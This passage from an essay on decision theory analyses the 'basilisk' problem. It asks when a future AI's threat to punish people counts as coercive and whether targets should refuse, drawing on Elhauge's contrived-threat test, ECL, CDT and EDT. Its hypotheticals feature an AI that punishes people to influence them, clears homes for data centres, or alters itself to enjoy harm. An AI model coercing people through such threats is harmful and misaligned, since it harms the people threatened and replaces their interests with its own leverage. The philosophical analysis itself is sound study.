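This only helps if we know what the default is. If we took punishment as the default, the threat would look like an offer to spare her. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the legal scholar Elhauge (2016) proposes a test for threats to do something lawful. Such a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the person making it would not have carried out the act if they had been unable to threaten it. An AI that punishes people only to influence them fails this test because its threat is contrived.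 An AI that would have cleared people's homes to build data centres anyway, but spares those who help it, is giving a warning and making an offer.

The target is also better off if others know that she will refuse threats and accept offers. If they know this, she gets 0 instead of losing 10 in the threat case, and gains 20 instead of nothing in the offer case. So a single rule, choosing the policy that does best given how others will predict her, leads her to refuse the threat and accept the offer without a special exception for threats.

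These tests leave some hard cases. An AI could alter itself to enjoy hurting people, and it would then hurt them even if it couldn't use the harm as a threat. By Elhauge's test its threats would become warnings, unless we also consider why it altered itself. Two parties may also sincerely disagree about the default. Suppose A agents have always helped B agents, and now say they will stop unless B agents do more in return. This is a threat if the default is that A agents keep helping, but if the default is that everyone serves their own values, as in Oesterheld's version of ECL, A agents are only declining to give something away. Treutlein had the same difficulty choosing a default for his bargaining solution. An agent who refuses everything she regards as a threat could refuse fair bargains, or fight over them.

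### Which objections also count against cooperation?

The objection that punishment comes too late applies equally to acausal cooperation. A cooperator who serves a distant agent's values also gives something up without causing anything she wants. A follower of CDT can use this objection, since she rejects both kinds of acausal reasoning, but a supporter of ECL can't. The target is protected if the AI follows CDT or has some other reason not to punish her. Following CDT herself doesn't protect her, because she should still help if she is more than 10% sure that an AI will punish her otherwise.

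A follower of EDT can refuse the basilisk if it predicts well, even though she pays in XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail she has already received a letter, but when she imagines a future AI, she doesn't yet know whether it threatens people like her. Her refusing is evidence that it doesn't, so she has the same reason to refuse as she has to take one box in Newcomb's problem. She would give in only if she first became convinced that the AI would punish her, and an updateless agent might refuse even then.

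The objection from ignorance also applies to acausal trade with a particular partner, because each side has to predict whether the other will keep the bargain. It is weaker against ECL, which relies on a general resemblance between reasoners. Buhler raises the corresponding worry about ECL, that we may not be correlated with agents whose values differ from ours.

ECL has its own many-gods problem, since an act that serves some distant agents may harm others. Cooperators can partly avoid it by serving values that many agents are likely to share. That doesn't help someone who faces two AIs with opposite demands, because obeying one means defying the other. The case for refusing and the appeal to benevolence apply only to threats. An agent who refuses every offer of cooperation just misses the gains, and a benevolent AI would be willing to cooperate.

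Some people hope that distant agents will discourage threats. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, as summarised by Raemon, expects that if very advanced civilisations interact acausally, they will mostly settle on norms that many of them can accept, rather than make deals in pairs. Raemon compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not. Norms among the adults might not protect the child. Such norms would also depend on separate civilisations reasoning their way to the same conclusion and keeping to it without contact, so relying on the norms for protection already means relying on acausal cooperation.
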